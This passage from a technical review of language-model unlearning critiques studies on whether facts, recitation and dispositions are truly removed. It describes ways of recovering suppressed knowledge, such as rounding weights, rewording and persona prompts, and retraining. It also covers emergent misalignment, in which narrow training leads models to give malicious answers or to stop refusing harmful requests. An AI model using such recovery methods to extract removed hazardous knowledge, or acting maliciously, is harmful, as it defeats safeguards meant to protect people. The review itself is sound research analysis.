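To see how rounding could do this, suppose, as a simplification, that it keeps only multiples of 0.1. A weight of 0.32 then becomes 0.3. If unlearning has moved it to 0.29, it still becomes 0.3, so rounding has undone the unlearning for that weight. If unlearning moves every weight by a fiftieth of the gap between permitted values, only about one weight in 50 rounds to a different value. Those few weights move by a whole step, so rounding does not cancel the unlearning exactly, but suppression that relies on the combined effect of many small changes may not survive. The facts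 can be more durable, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced how much their models stored.

Rounding a model's weights uses no training data, so it can't teach the model anything. If an answer returns after rounding, either the unlearned weights still contained it or the model guessed. A model never trained on the forgotten data, rounded in the same way, would show how much guessing contributes. If the answer doesn't return, that is weaker evidence, because a large change to the weights can survive rounding whether it removed the fact or only suppressed it.

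### Rewording the questions

Rewording a question doesn't change the weights either. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's 200 fictional authors, then made it unlearn two of them, covered by 40 questions. They tried four unlearning methods that change the weights, and measured how closely the model's behaviour on ordinary questions matched that of a never-trained model. Three of the methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999, and RMU scored 0.765, where a higher score means a closer match.

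The researchers then asked the questions in eight other styles and had another language model judge whether each response revealed the answer. On average, 72.8% to 84.3% of responses revealed it, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for what they call the unprotected base model, presumably the model before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a summary published on 30 November 2026, describes a gap between how well models seem to forget information and how well they resist its recovery.

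That gap exists partly because the researchers used different measures. They compared the models with a never-trained model only on ordinary questions and used the judge only on reworded ones. One of the eight rewording styles was close to an ordinary question, and the judge found the answer in 77.5% to 82.5% of responses to that style, so the models may have given many of the same answers to ordinary questions. With only 40 questions, a statistical comparison with a never-trained model could easily miss a moderate difference.

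Some of the answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of recovery is the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which one model correctly gave as Kuwait City. A model with no information about him might well give the same answer. The judge also accepted some wrong answers. Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, but when a model called them an architect and a journalist, the judge counted this as revealing the answer. In a check of ten responses, the judge agreed with a human reader on seven, and in two of the other three it had accepted a wrong answer.

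A never-trained model might therefore score well above zero on the reworded questions. If it scored 50%, an unlearned model at 75% would have kept 25 of the 37.5 points separating the never-trained model from the base model, or 67%. If the never-trained model scored 70%, the unlearned model would have kept only 29%.

Guessing is unlikely to explain everything, though. One model gave the correct answer that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and another reproduced a long sentence about how the other author's parents had influenced his writing. If the results depended mainly on which questions were easy to guess, the same questions should also have scored high under every unlearning method. The correlations between methods were weak, at most 0.29, though an unreliable judge would also weaken them.

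Translating the questions into seven languages recovered much less. Only 2.95% of responses passed a test of word overlap with the correct answer. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the researchers compared the responses with English answers, a correct response in Arabic script would share hardly any words with the English one, so the low figure may reflect the scoring more than the models.

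### Choosing an answer and writing one

Unlearning can also affect one form of question more than another. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased 18 concepts from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, including Harry Potter and the Second World War. They wrote each test question in two forms, multiple choice with four options and open-ended. After unlearning with RMU, Gemma chose the right option for 43.4% of the questions but wrote the right answer for only 7.3%.

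Accounting for chance makes the difference smaller. Guessing gives about 25% with four options and almost nothing with none, so the multiple-choice score is about 18 points above chance and the written score about 7. The written score may also reflect a broader loss of ability. After RMU, Gemma wrote the right answer to 46.0% of questions on similar topics that it was supposed to keep, compared with 78.4% when the researchers instead added noise to a few of its token vectors. Calderon and colleagues found differences between forms of question in models that had not undergone unlearning, so such a difference alone is not evidence of suppression.

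In a separate test, Suslik and colleagues retrained the models on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. RMU had lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy to 22.8%, no better than guessing. After retraining, accuracy returned to 70–76% in models that had been unlearned with earlier methods. But these paragraphs, unlike the facts in Deeb and Roger's test, could have taught the models some of the answers.

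The researchers suspected that some knowledge survives because most methods change only the feed-forward layers and ignore the vectors that the model first looks up for each token. Their own method, EMBER, splits these vectors into directions that small groups of related tokens share, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". It then removes the directions related to the concept. If $e_t$ is the vector for token $t$, $z_i$ is a shared direction and $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of it the token contains, the edit is

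$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i,$$

where $F$ is the set of directions for the concept. With $\delta = 1$ the edit subtracts exactly what the method found, and larger values subtract more. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept.

EMBER alone lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on the concepts to 45.8%. Adding noise to the same token vectors left it at 76.9%, and replacing them with an average vector left it at 69.6%. So the effect depends on the particular directions EMBER changes, and some of the model's knowledge of a concept seems to depend on the token vectors.

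With EMBER and a matching edit to the feed-forward layers, Llama reached only 35% after retraining. If the paragraphs alone had been enough to teach most of the answers, this model should have learned them too. Much of the 70–76% reached with earlier methods therefore probably came from knowledge that had survived unlearning. But changing the token vectors might also make it harder for the model to learn anything new about Hogwarts. Training a model that had never seen the topic on the same paragraphs would help settle this, but making a version of Llama without any training text about the Second World War would be very expensive.

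### Telling relearning, guessing and survival apart

Related knowledge can make relearning fast even when a fact is gone. A model that has lost everything about one battle but still knows the war, the countries and the generals needs only a few details to answer questions about the battle. Deeb and Roger raise this problem with tests of relearning speed, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether a given number of training steps is few or many. Feng, Xu and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. They show that some tests add so much new information that they re-teach the model, and that results vary considerably from task to task.

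The best control is a model that was never trained on the removed facts and goes through the same test. It has the same related knowledge, sees the same retraining text and can use the same clues in the questions. Suppose retraining raises the control's score from 25% to 45% and the unlearned model's from 25% to 55%, while the original model scores 60%. The unlearned model would have gained 20 of its 30 points even if the facts had been gone. The other 10 points are evidence that knowledge of the facts survived, and they make up two-thirds of the original model's 15-point advantage over the retrained control.

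The never-trained model's score before retraining would show how much it can guess. Researchers can also look for clues in the wording. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) found 21 WMDP cybersecurity questions on which retraining had raised accuracy. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 questions (52%), compared with one of the other seven (14%). The difference could be chance, but a model that always chose the longest option would still get 52% on the 21 questions without knowing anything about cybersecurity.

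Retraining on multiple-choice questions could teach a model this habit even if the facts are independent of each other. Some of the WMDP answers recovered in Deeb and Roger's experiment may therefore be such guesses. Their questions about the years of events are a cleaner test, because every option is a four-digit year.

### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Lee and colleagues' earlier experiment with English and Korean included a model that had never been trained on the material to be forgotten, which most studies lack. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, they also tested whether *distillation*, which trains a new network to copy another model's outputs, could make ordinary unlearning harder to reverse. They trained one model on both languages and another on English and arithmetic. They then suppressed Korean in the first and some of the arithmetic in the second, using Gradient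 Difference, RMU or a method that pushes the output towards equal probabilities. They distilled each unlearned model into a new network that started from random weights. For comparison, they trained models on data without the material to be forgotten.

Networks trained to copy the unlearned models' outputs recovered the suppressed abilities much more slowly than the unlearned models did. If unlearning had removed the abilities, both kinds of network would have had to learn them almost from scratch, and copying would have made little difference. An unlearned model's weights must therefore contain something that speeds up relearning and that copying its outputs does not transfer.

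Distillation can pass on only what the first model's outputs reveal, but those outputs include probabilities for answers the model would never give. In most of the models Shone and Dunlap tested, those probabilities still usually favoured the right answer, and a network that copied them closely enough might favour it too. Distillation therefore works best when the first model's outputs contain as little as possible about the forbidden subject.

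Making the copies also takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues trained each copy for as many steps as the original model, on the same data, including the Korean text. This gives up much of the saving that makes unlearning attractive over retraining. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would lose less, because it has to do the copying anyway.

### Removing only what is specific to a fact

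Sondej and Yang claim that unlearning can work without a new network if it is selective enough. They argue that ordinary unlearning damages representations that many facts share, and that retraining on other facts repairs them. In Llama 3.2 1B, they compared the weight changes that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" with those that would unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.84, so a small step that unlearns the first fact would also considerably damage the second.

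Their method, called CIR, filters both factors of each feed-forward update, $-\eta\, g x^\top$, before applying it. It strips the layer's input $x$ of its average across the forget set and of the 24 directions along which it varies most there. It strips $g$, the loss gradient at the layer's output, of its average and 36 such directions. The remainder should be mostly specific to the fact, so the update should affect little else.

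They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B, using biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Like Deeb and Roger, they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. They report that, after retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best earlier method for biology and 30 times as much for cybersecurity. They stopped CIR when the model's loss on general text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the earlier methods to raise it by up to 3%. Unlearning each fact took less than three seconds on one GPU.

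Such large ratios partly reflect how little the earlier methods achieved. If one method lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and another by 24, the ratio is 80, but neither drop by itself shows how much knowledge is left. A cybersecurity experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. It allowed a 0.5% rise in general loss, and the earlier method left accuracy at 57.2% after retraining. Adding the filter to that method lowered accuracy to 43.7%, and also changing the training objective lowered it to 37.4%. The full method therefore removed about 60% of the above-chance accuracy that the earlier method left. These figures are rough because each subject had only a few dozen test questions.

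Sondej and Yang also ran unlearning 50 times and retrained the model after each run. Retraining reversed only the forgetting that happened after general performance began to suffer. This supports their view that damage to shared representations makes unlearning reversible. Such damage might explain the high recovery in Deeb and Roger's experiment, which allowed accuracy on other knowledge to fall by up to 5%.

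But this test can't show that CIR removes facts, because retraining on some facts brings back others only if the same change suppresses them all. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss knowledge if each fact was hidden in a different part of the model's weights. CIR is designed to make changes specific to each fact, so even if it only suppressed the facts, retraining on some would do little to restore the others. A stricter test would teach the model some invented facts, unlearn them with CIR, and then teach it the same facts again. Relearning them no faster than a model never trained on them would be much better evidence of removal.

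## Why removing one fact disturbs others

Unlearning can fail in two opposite ways. It can damage facts that the model was supposed to keep, which is expected if facts share components. For example, a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books also became less familiar with English mythology. The target fact can also survive if facts support one another, because the model can still infer it from others it knows. Shared components can also cause both failures at once.

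Suppose two groups of neurons make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". One group responds to all Paris landmarks and adds 3 to the score of "Paris", while the other responds only to the tower and adds 2. When the prompt is about the Louvre, the first group again adds 3, and a third group that responds only to the Louvre adds 1. "Rome" scores 2.5 in both cases.

Switching off the tower's own neurons leaves "Paris" at 3, so the fact survives. Switching off the shared neurons lowers "Paris" to 2 for the tower and to 1 for the Louvre, so the model now answers "Rome" for both. If the retain set includes the Louvre, training will protect the shared neurons, which provide most of the support for the fact it is meant to remove. Training could still add a neuron that lowers "Paris" whenever the tower comes up, but that would suppress the fact without removing it.

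### Damage to unrelated neighbours

To measure accidental damage, researchers need facts that resemble the target but aren't logically connected to it, and a model that was not trained on the target. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides both. The team trained pairs of models with up to eight billion weights. In each pair, the *standard* model learned from ordinary web text, while the *perturbed* model learned from the same text with insertions such as book passages, invented biographies and exam questions. The team randomly chose how often each item appeared, from never to 256 times. The insertions made up only 0.016% of the largest training set, which had 500 billion tokens, so the standard model is a nearly ideal example of a model never trained on the inserted material.

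The unlearning test used biographies and passages from little-known books that the largest perturbed model had seen 256 times. Half of these became the forget set. A perfect method would lower the model's performance on that half to the standard model's level and leave its performance on the other half unchanged.

Wei and colleagues tried three methods, including RMU, and none reached this target. All three moved the model towards the standard model on both halves. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so the methods had no examples of the material they were supposed to protect. But when the researchers used the second half itself as the retain set, the overall pattern stayed the same, and two of the three methods did worse.

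One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so logical connections can't explain the damage. The facts might share weights. But the biographies also share a template, so a method could meet much of its objective by disrupting any text in that format. The result shows that current methods are imprecise, but not that the biographies are impossible to separate.

Similar interference occurs when models learn. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, contains pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. The perturbed models did worse on the partners of sentences they had seen in training than on new sentences. Less similar material caused little interference. Models trained with only one of the three broad kinds of insertion (copyrighted-style text, personal details or test questions) behaved much like models trained with all three.

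### A measure of entanglement

If sharing causes these failures, facts with more connections should respond differently to unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with prompts about Harry Potter and about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. For each subject, they built a graph that links names appearing together in the source text. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 names and 35,922 links. They then gave each prompt $x$ an *entanglement* score,

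$$E(x) = \sum_{n \in x} \text{freq}(n)\; 0.85^{\,h(n)},$$

where $n$ runs over the names in the prompt, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the name occurs in it, and $h(n)$ is the number of links to the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions only Hermione scores 1 if she is a central figure. Adding two more central figures and three names one link away raises the score to $3 + 3 \times 0.85 = 5.55$.

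The researchers used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights and two unlearning methods. One was Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains a model to give generic continuations. The other was gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained text. The researchers used other language models to assess how factual the responses were.

Before unlearning, the correlation between entanglement and recall was 0.39 to 0.51, so entanglement accounted for about 15–26% of the variation in recall. After Eldan and Russinovich's method, the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25. Prompts with high entanglement scores, which had been the most likely to get a factual answer, were now somewhat less likely than others to get one.

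Weakening every answer equally would not reverse the correlation. Shah and colleagues suggest that facts with many connections share weights with many other facts in the forget set. If ten of those facts use the same component, gradient ascent pushes against it ten times, compared with once for a component that serves a single fact. Sharing weights, which had helped the model recall these facts, would then expose them to more damage.

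As a test of cause and effect, a language model rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts on each subject. The rewrites changed how many names a prompt contained but were supposed to keep its meaning.

| Change to the prompts | Recall after Eldan and Russinovich's method | Recall after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Names added to low-scoring prompts | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Names removed from high-scoring prompts | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

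All four changes went in the direction the correlations predicted. Shah and colleagues call this their central evidence that unlearning acts on the underlying structure of knowledge, not just on the output.

### Storage, wording or frequency

The experiment shows that changing a prompt changes the response, but not how the model stores a fact. The score depends on the names in the prompt, so two prompts about the same fact can have very different scores. The exact calculation is also unclear. Under the formula, a score can't exceed the number of names in the prompt, counting repeats, yet the researchers report 71.2 for one version of a Harry Potter prompt.

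The rewrites changed how much detail the prompts contained, as well as their scores. One original prompt said that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during "the battle". The rewrite named the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. Another rewrite removed names, turning a sentence that named four senators who co-sponsored climate legislation into "Several senators co-sponsored the climate legislation." A model can sound knowledgeable by repeating names from a detailed prompt, while a vague prompt encourages a vague response. Under the published instructions, the judges assess what share of a response is factual without seeing the question or the fact that the response should contain.

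The results for gradient ascent have another explanation. Names from the forget set could trigger a disturbance, as cybersecurity text does in some of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined. Recall would then be lower for prompts with more of these names, even if the facts were still in the weights. Shah and colleagues think gradient ascent comes closer to genuine erasure, but recall rose from 0.37 to 0.62 when they changed only the prompts. Using fewer names in a prompt can't restore a fact the model has lost, so either some of the knowledge survived or the vaguer prompts were easier to answer factually.

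They also rephrased each question in several persuasive styles. One prompt, for example, addressed the model as "a Hogwarts records official" and asked it to confirm which house Draco Malfoy was in. Prompts that appealed to authority in this way had the highest entanglement scores on average. Given the negative correlation between entanglement and recall, they should have lowered recall after gradient ascent, but they raised it in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The correlation appeared among prompts of the same style, so both findings can be true, but some effect of wording must have outweighed the effect of entanglement.

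Frequency could explain much of the correlation before unlearning. Central characters have many connections, but they also appear more often in the training text. After training on an invented biography repeated 16 times, one Hubble model could supply missing personal details almost perfectly when given the rest of the biography. The number of repetitions was random, so it was unrelated to how well connected the person was. A better test of entanglement would insert facts equally often but vary their number of connections.

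### Working out a deleted fact

Even perfect removal of a fact from the weights may not stop a model from working it out. Suppose a model knows three facts about a family:

1. A is B's mother.
2. A is C's mother.
3. B and C are full siblings.

Suppose a model has learned that A is B's mother, that A is C's mother, and that B and C are full siblings. If an engineer deletes only the first fact, a model that can combine the other two can still conclude that A is B's mother, because full siblings have the same mother.

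A model can infer a deleted fact from other facts without still storing it. This would be possible even if each fact had its own neuron and the engineer had deleted exactly the right one. A model trained on those other facts but never on the deleted one could reach the same conclusion. The unlearned model could therefore perfectly match that model, and so count as a case of removal, while still giving the answer.

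*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a benchmark for this problem, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. It uses 48 rules to determine which family facts follow from others. *Deep unlearning* requires that the target fact no longer follow from the facts the model retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* looks for related facts that a model retains and uses another language model to judge whether they reveal the target fact.

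In the family example, the engineer also has to delete either the second or the third fact. Preventing one failure therefore causes some of the other, because the model loses a fact that nobody asked to remove.

### Cutting the supporting facts

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to make this choice automatically. Their method searches a model for chains of facts that connect the two people or things in the target fact, and checks whether each chain implies the target. It then chooses facts to delete so that every chain loses at least one. Of the sets that would do this, it picks the one with the lowest total model confidence, which mathematicians call a *minimum cut*.

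Suppose the family has another child, D, who is a full sibling of both B and C. The model's confidence is 0.9 that A is C's mother, 0.8 that A is D's mother, 0.5 that B and C are siblings, 0.7 that B and D are, and 0.6 that C and D are. Deleting the two remaining facts about A would remove a total confidence of 1.7. Deleting B's two sibling relationships would remove only 1.2 and also break every chain from A to B, so the method would delete those. The model could then no longer infer who B's mother is, but it would also have lost the facts about B's siblings.

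The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from Harry Potter. They chose the 100 targets with the most supporting chains, such as the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. For a chain $P$, let $C(P)$ be the model's confidence in its weakest fact. The chain's score is

$$s(P) = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{after}}(P)}{C_{\text{before}}(P)},$$

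or simply 1 if the model gets any fact in the chain wrong. They averaged this over all chains, and also measured how often the model's answers about neighbouring facts outside the chains stayed the same. These are the results for gradient ascent:

| Facts unlearned | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
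| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

With all five methods tested, the minimum cut weakened the chains more than unlearning the targets alone did. In Qwen, it also changed more neighbouring answers with every method. Gemma's perfect score in the last row does not indicate success, since every neighbouring answer changed and the model's score on a reasoning test fell to zero.

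Some of the improvement in Qwen came from using more examples. The minimum cut enlarged the forget set from 100 to 236 examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the target-only set to the same size, its score with gradient ascent rose to 0.871, and the minimum cut's advantage fell from 0.127 to 0.055. The advantage shrank but remained with all five methods.

In the first row of the table, unlearning only the targets in Qwen weakened the chains by 0.799, even though the supporting facts in each chain were not among that chain's own targets. About 11.5% of neighbouring answers changed. If supporting facts had gone wrong independently at that rate, a chain of three would have broken only 31% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.799 score also counts partial losses of confidence and some targets may have served as supporting facts for others. Still, unlearning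 seems to have damaged facts that imply the target more than other neighbouring facts.

That damage also depended on the training method. The researchers repeated the experiment with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With one version of gradient ascent, the score for unlearning only the targets fell from 0.839 to −0.643, which means confidence in many supporting facts had risen. Both experiments started from the same model, which had already learned the facts, so the amount of collateral damage can't directly measure how the model stored them.

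None of these scores shows whether a model could still work out the target, because they measure confidence only in the supporting facts found so far, and the model might know others. The score can also overstate success, because one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a supporting fact counts as breaking the whole chain, even if the model could recall that fact when asked another way.

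### Changing linked facts by editing and unlearning

Editing may tend towards one of these two failures and unlearning towards the other. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics into hierarchies, from broad concepts to specific details. They changed facts at each level, using between one and 10,000 training examples, and tested the models on related facts with multiple-choice questions.

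They concluded that editing tends to spread too far and unlearning not far enough. On open-ended questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, they found these failure rates:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old fact remains | 20% | 35% |
| The change spreads to other facts | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated knowledge gets worse | 18% | 10% |

The unlearning method in this comparison, ReLearn, redirected each fact to a new answer, so the comparison is less about deletion than it sounds. The measurements of how far changes spread are also hard to interpret, because Luo and colleagues used accuracy on questions that link several facts, but counted wrong answers as excessive spread after editing and right answers as insufficient spread after unlearning. An accuracy of 70% would therefore count as 30% excessive spread after editing and 70% insufficient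 spread after unlearning.

Some related answers should change after an edit. If an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the model should stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. An evaluation has to separate these consequences from accidental damage, and accuracy alone doesn't do that. Many of the detailed accuracies are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the detailed accuracies on the edited subjects are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each was measured on only about 24 questions.

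A further experiment changed five facts one after another in three models. With editing, accuracy on the first fact barely moved, from 55.0% after the first change to 53.5% after the fifth. With unlearning, it fell from 54.2% to 27.2%, close to chance. If accuracy here counts the replacement answer, as the set-up suggests, the later rounds of unlearning undid the first change, though the original answer did not necessarily return. A developer who handles deletion requests one at a time would therefore have to recheck earlier requests after each new one.

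## Whether skills and behaviours are stored like facts

People may want a model to unlearn more than facts. A publisher may want it to stop reciting a book word for word, and a developer may want to change a *disposition*, a general tendency such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user. Unlearning can also unintentionally damage skills such as arithmetic. A single account of storage fits recitation, facts and skills fairly well. On this account, they differ mainly in how much else the model uses the same weights for. Dispositions fit less well, because training on one narrow subject can change how a model behaves on many others.

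### Sorting weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the directions in a model's weights by *loss curvature* and tested which abilities depended on which directions. Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Moving a distance $\varepsilon$ along a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\varepsilon^2$. For example, a move of 0.5 raises the loss by about 1 if the curvature is 8, but only by about 0.01 if the curvature is 0.08.

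Earlier research had linked memorised text to high curvature. Reciting a passage exactly depends on precise settings, so a small change in the wrong direction can spoil it. But that direction differs from passage to passage. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest, and that all of them also depend on one shared direction, perhaps for grammar, with a curvature of 1. Averaged over all the passages, each passage's own direction has a curvature of only 0.1, a tenth of the shared one's. The directions that look flat on average may therefore be the ones that hold memorised text.

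Exact curvatures are impractical to compute for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation. Let $a$ be the input to a weight matrix $W$ and $g$ the gradient of the loss at its output. For a direction $uv^\top$, which is an outer product like those in an associative memory, the average curvature is roughly

$$h(uv^\top) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot g)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot a)^2\big].$$

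The second factor is large if many inputs activate the direction strongly, and the first is large if the loss depends on what the direction adds to the output. The researchers estimated both from about 20 million tokens of text. They chose vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ along the main axes of variation, where the two factors are $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, and rewrote the matrix as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j .$$

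They kept pairs in descending order of the product $\lambda_i \mu_j$ until the kept products made up 60% of the total curvature, and set $C_{ij}$ to zero for every other pair. For example, if the $\lambda$ values are 4 and 1 and the $\mu$ values are 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first is already 60% of the total, so the edit sets $C_{ij}$ to zero for the other three pairs.

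### What the edit removed

The main experiment used OLMo 2 7B, a 32-layer model with public training data. The researchers edited only the input vectors of the feed-forward neurons in layers 23 to 25. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9% of the passages before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On well-known historical quotations, which were not used to design the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

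BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that trains on examples of memorised text, did almost as well on the passages (6.0%) but left the model reciting 60.0% of the quotations. Given memorised text, the model mostly produced nonsense, often repeating the word "measure". This resembled the topic-triggered noise in some of the 23 unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap examined. After the curvature edit, the model usually wrote fluent text with different details. For instance, given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, it still placed the Dursleys in Privet Drive but added "London", which isn't in the original sentence.

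Merullo and colleagues also edited an image model trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures, which it could only have learned by memorising them. After the edit, the model gave these pictures their random label 3.5% of the time, down from 81.6%, and the correct label 66.5% of the time, up from 10.5%. The model had evidently learned to recognise most of these pictures, but the memorised labels had overridden that ability.

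The language model's other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. So the edit mainly damaged recall, and the model could still understand the questions and write answers.

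Accuracy hardly changed on facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% on the least common ones, such as a company's chief executive. This fits the curvature account, since a direction that the model rarely uses contributes little to the average curvature.

On a reasoning task that required tracking three shuffled objects, the model's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 37.2%. Guessing would give 33%, so the model had almost no ability there to lose. But it kept its accuracy on reasoning tasks it could already do. On true-or-false logical expressions, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

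### Why arithmetic suffered

Arithmetic declined more than factual recall, although it seems closer to reasoning than to recitation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7% after the edit. In one problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, in the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

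Because errors in a calculation accumulate, general damage to a model could look like a specific loss of arithmetic. If a problem has five steps and accuracy on each falls from 95% to 85%, the share of correct answers falls from 77% to 44%. But BalancedSubnet lowered the GSM8K score only to 61.0%, even though it damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text slightly more than the curvature edit did. Arithmetic must therefore depend more than most abilities on the directions that the curvature edit removed.

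Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. One is that the model may have memorised the answers to sums, as it memorises facts. There are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and each answer takes at most about 7.5 bits to store. At 2 bits per weight, all the answers would fit in about 30,000 of the model's seven billion weights.

The other explanation is that the model calculates the answer, but with weights that do little else. Directions for carrying digits would be active on only a small share of ordinary text, so their average curvature would be low even if they implemented a general rule. Merullo and colleagues cite research supporting both possibilities. One study found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules, and another found that the models add numbers using trigonometry.

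Low curvature therefore shows that the model uses a direction rarely or weakly, not that the direction stores a memorised item. This means that dividing facts from skills is of limited use. A skill that depends on specialised weights can be as vulnerable as an obscure fact, while a common fact can survive along with general reasoning. Each of the sorted directions also runs through many neurons, so a specialised ability isn't necessarily confined to a few of them. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memorised text completely, and expect that some of it could return with further training.

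### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can change a model's dispositions across a much wider range of subjects, which usually doesn't happen with facts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure computer code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This broad misbehaviour after narrow training is called *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical or risky financial advice.

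*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears in models of different families and sizes. It appears even when training can make only a rank-one change to the weights, like a ROME edit. For one feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, such a change has about 18,000 adjustable numbers, compared with the model's eight billion weights. That leaves very little room for new knowledge about how to misbehave in many fields, so the training more likely changes how the model uses knowledge it already has.

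One explanation is that the narrow training strengthens a general signal, such as one for a malicious character. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites evidence that features representing a persona can control emergent misalignment. But the experiments on editing and localisation showed that changing one part of a model can control a behaviour even if the behaviour doesn't normally come from that part.

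Another explanation is that the activations for different prompts overlap. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on the prompts used to test for broad misalignment. The more the two sets of activations overlapped, the more similar the shifts were. The researchers could also use the original model's activations on the test prompts to predict how misaligned its answers would be after training. This resembles interference between associations with overlapping keys, but the "value" that spreads is a behaviour instead of an answer such as "Paris".

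The two explanations are compatible, since a general signal would also make the shifts similar. The same researchers tried different learning schedules to see whether one model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong example of this, which suggests that the broad change is an easy solution to reach through training. However, they tested only one narrow task.

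Some of the effect may also come from how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its own benchmark covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

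### A similar spread from unlearning

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found that unlearning a disposition on one subject can change it on others. They applied unlearning to a model's refusals, either of harmful cybersecurity requests or of requests in a broader category they call "safety". They then measured how often the model refused requests in seven categories. These are the refusal rates in per cent, before unlearning and after unlearning refusals in each of the two categories:

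| Type of request | Mistral 7B: before | after cybersecurity | after safety | Qwen 2.5 7B: before | after cybersecurity | after safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
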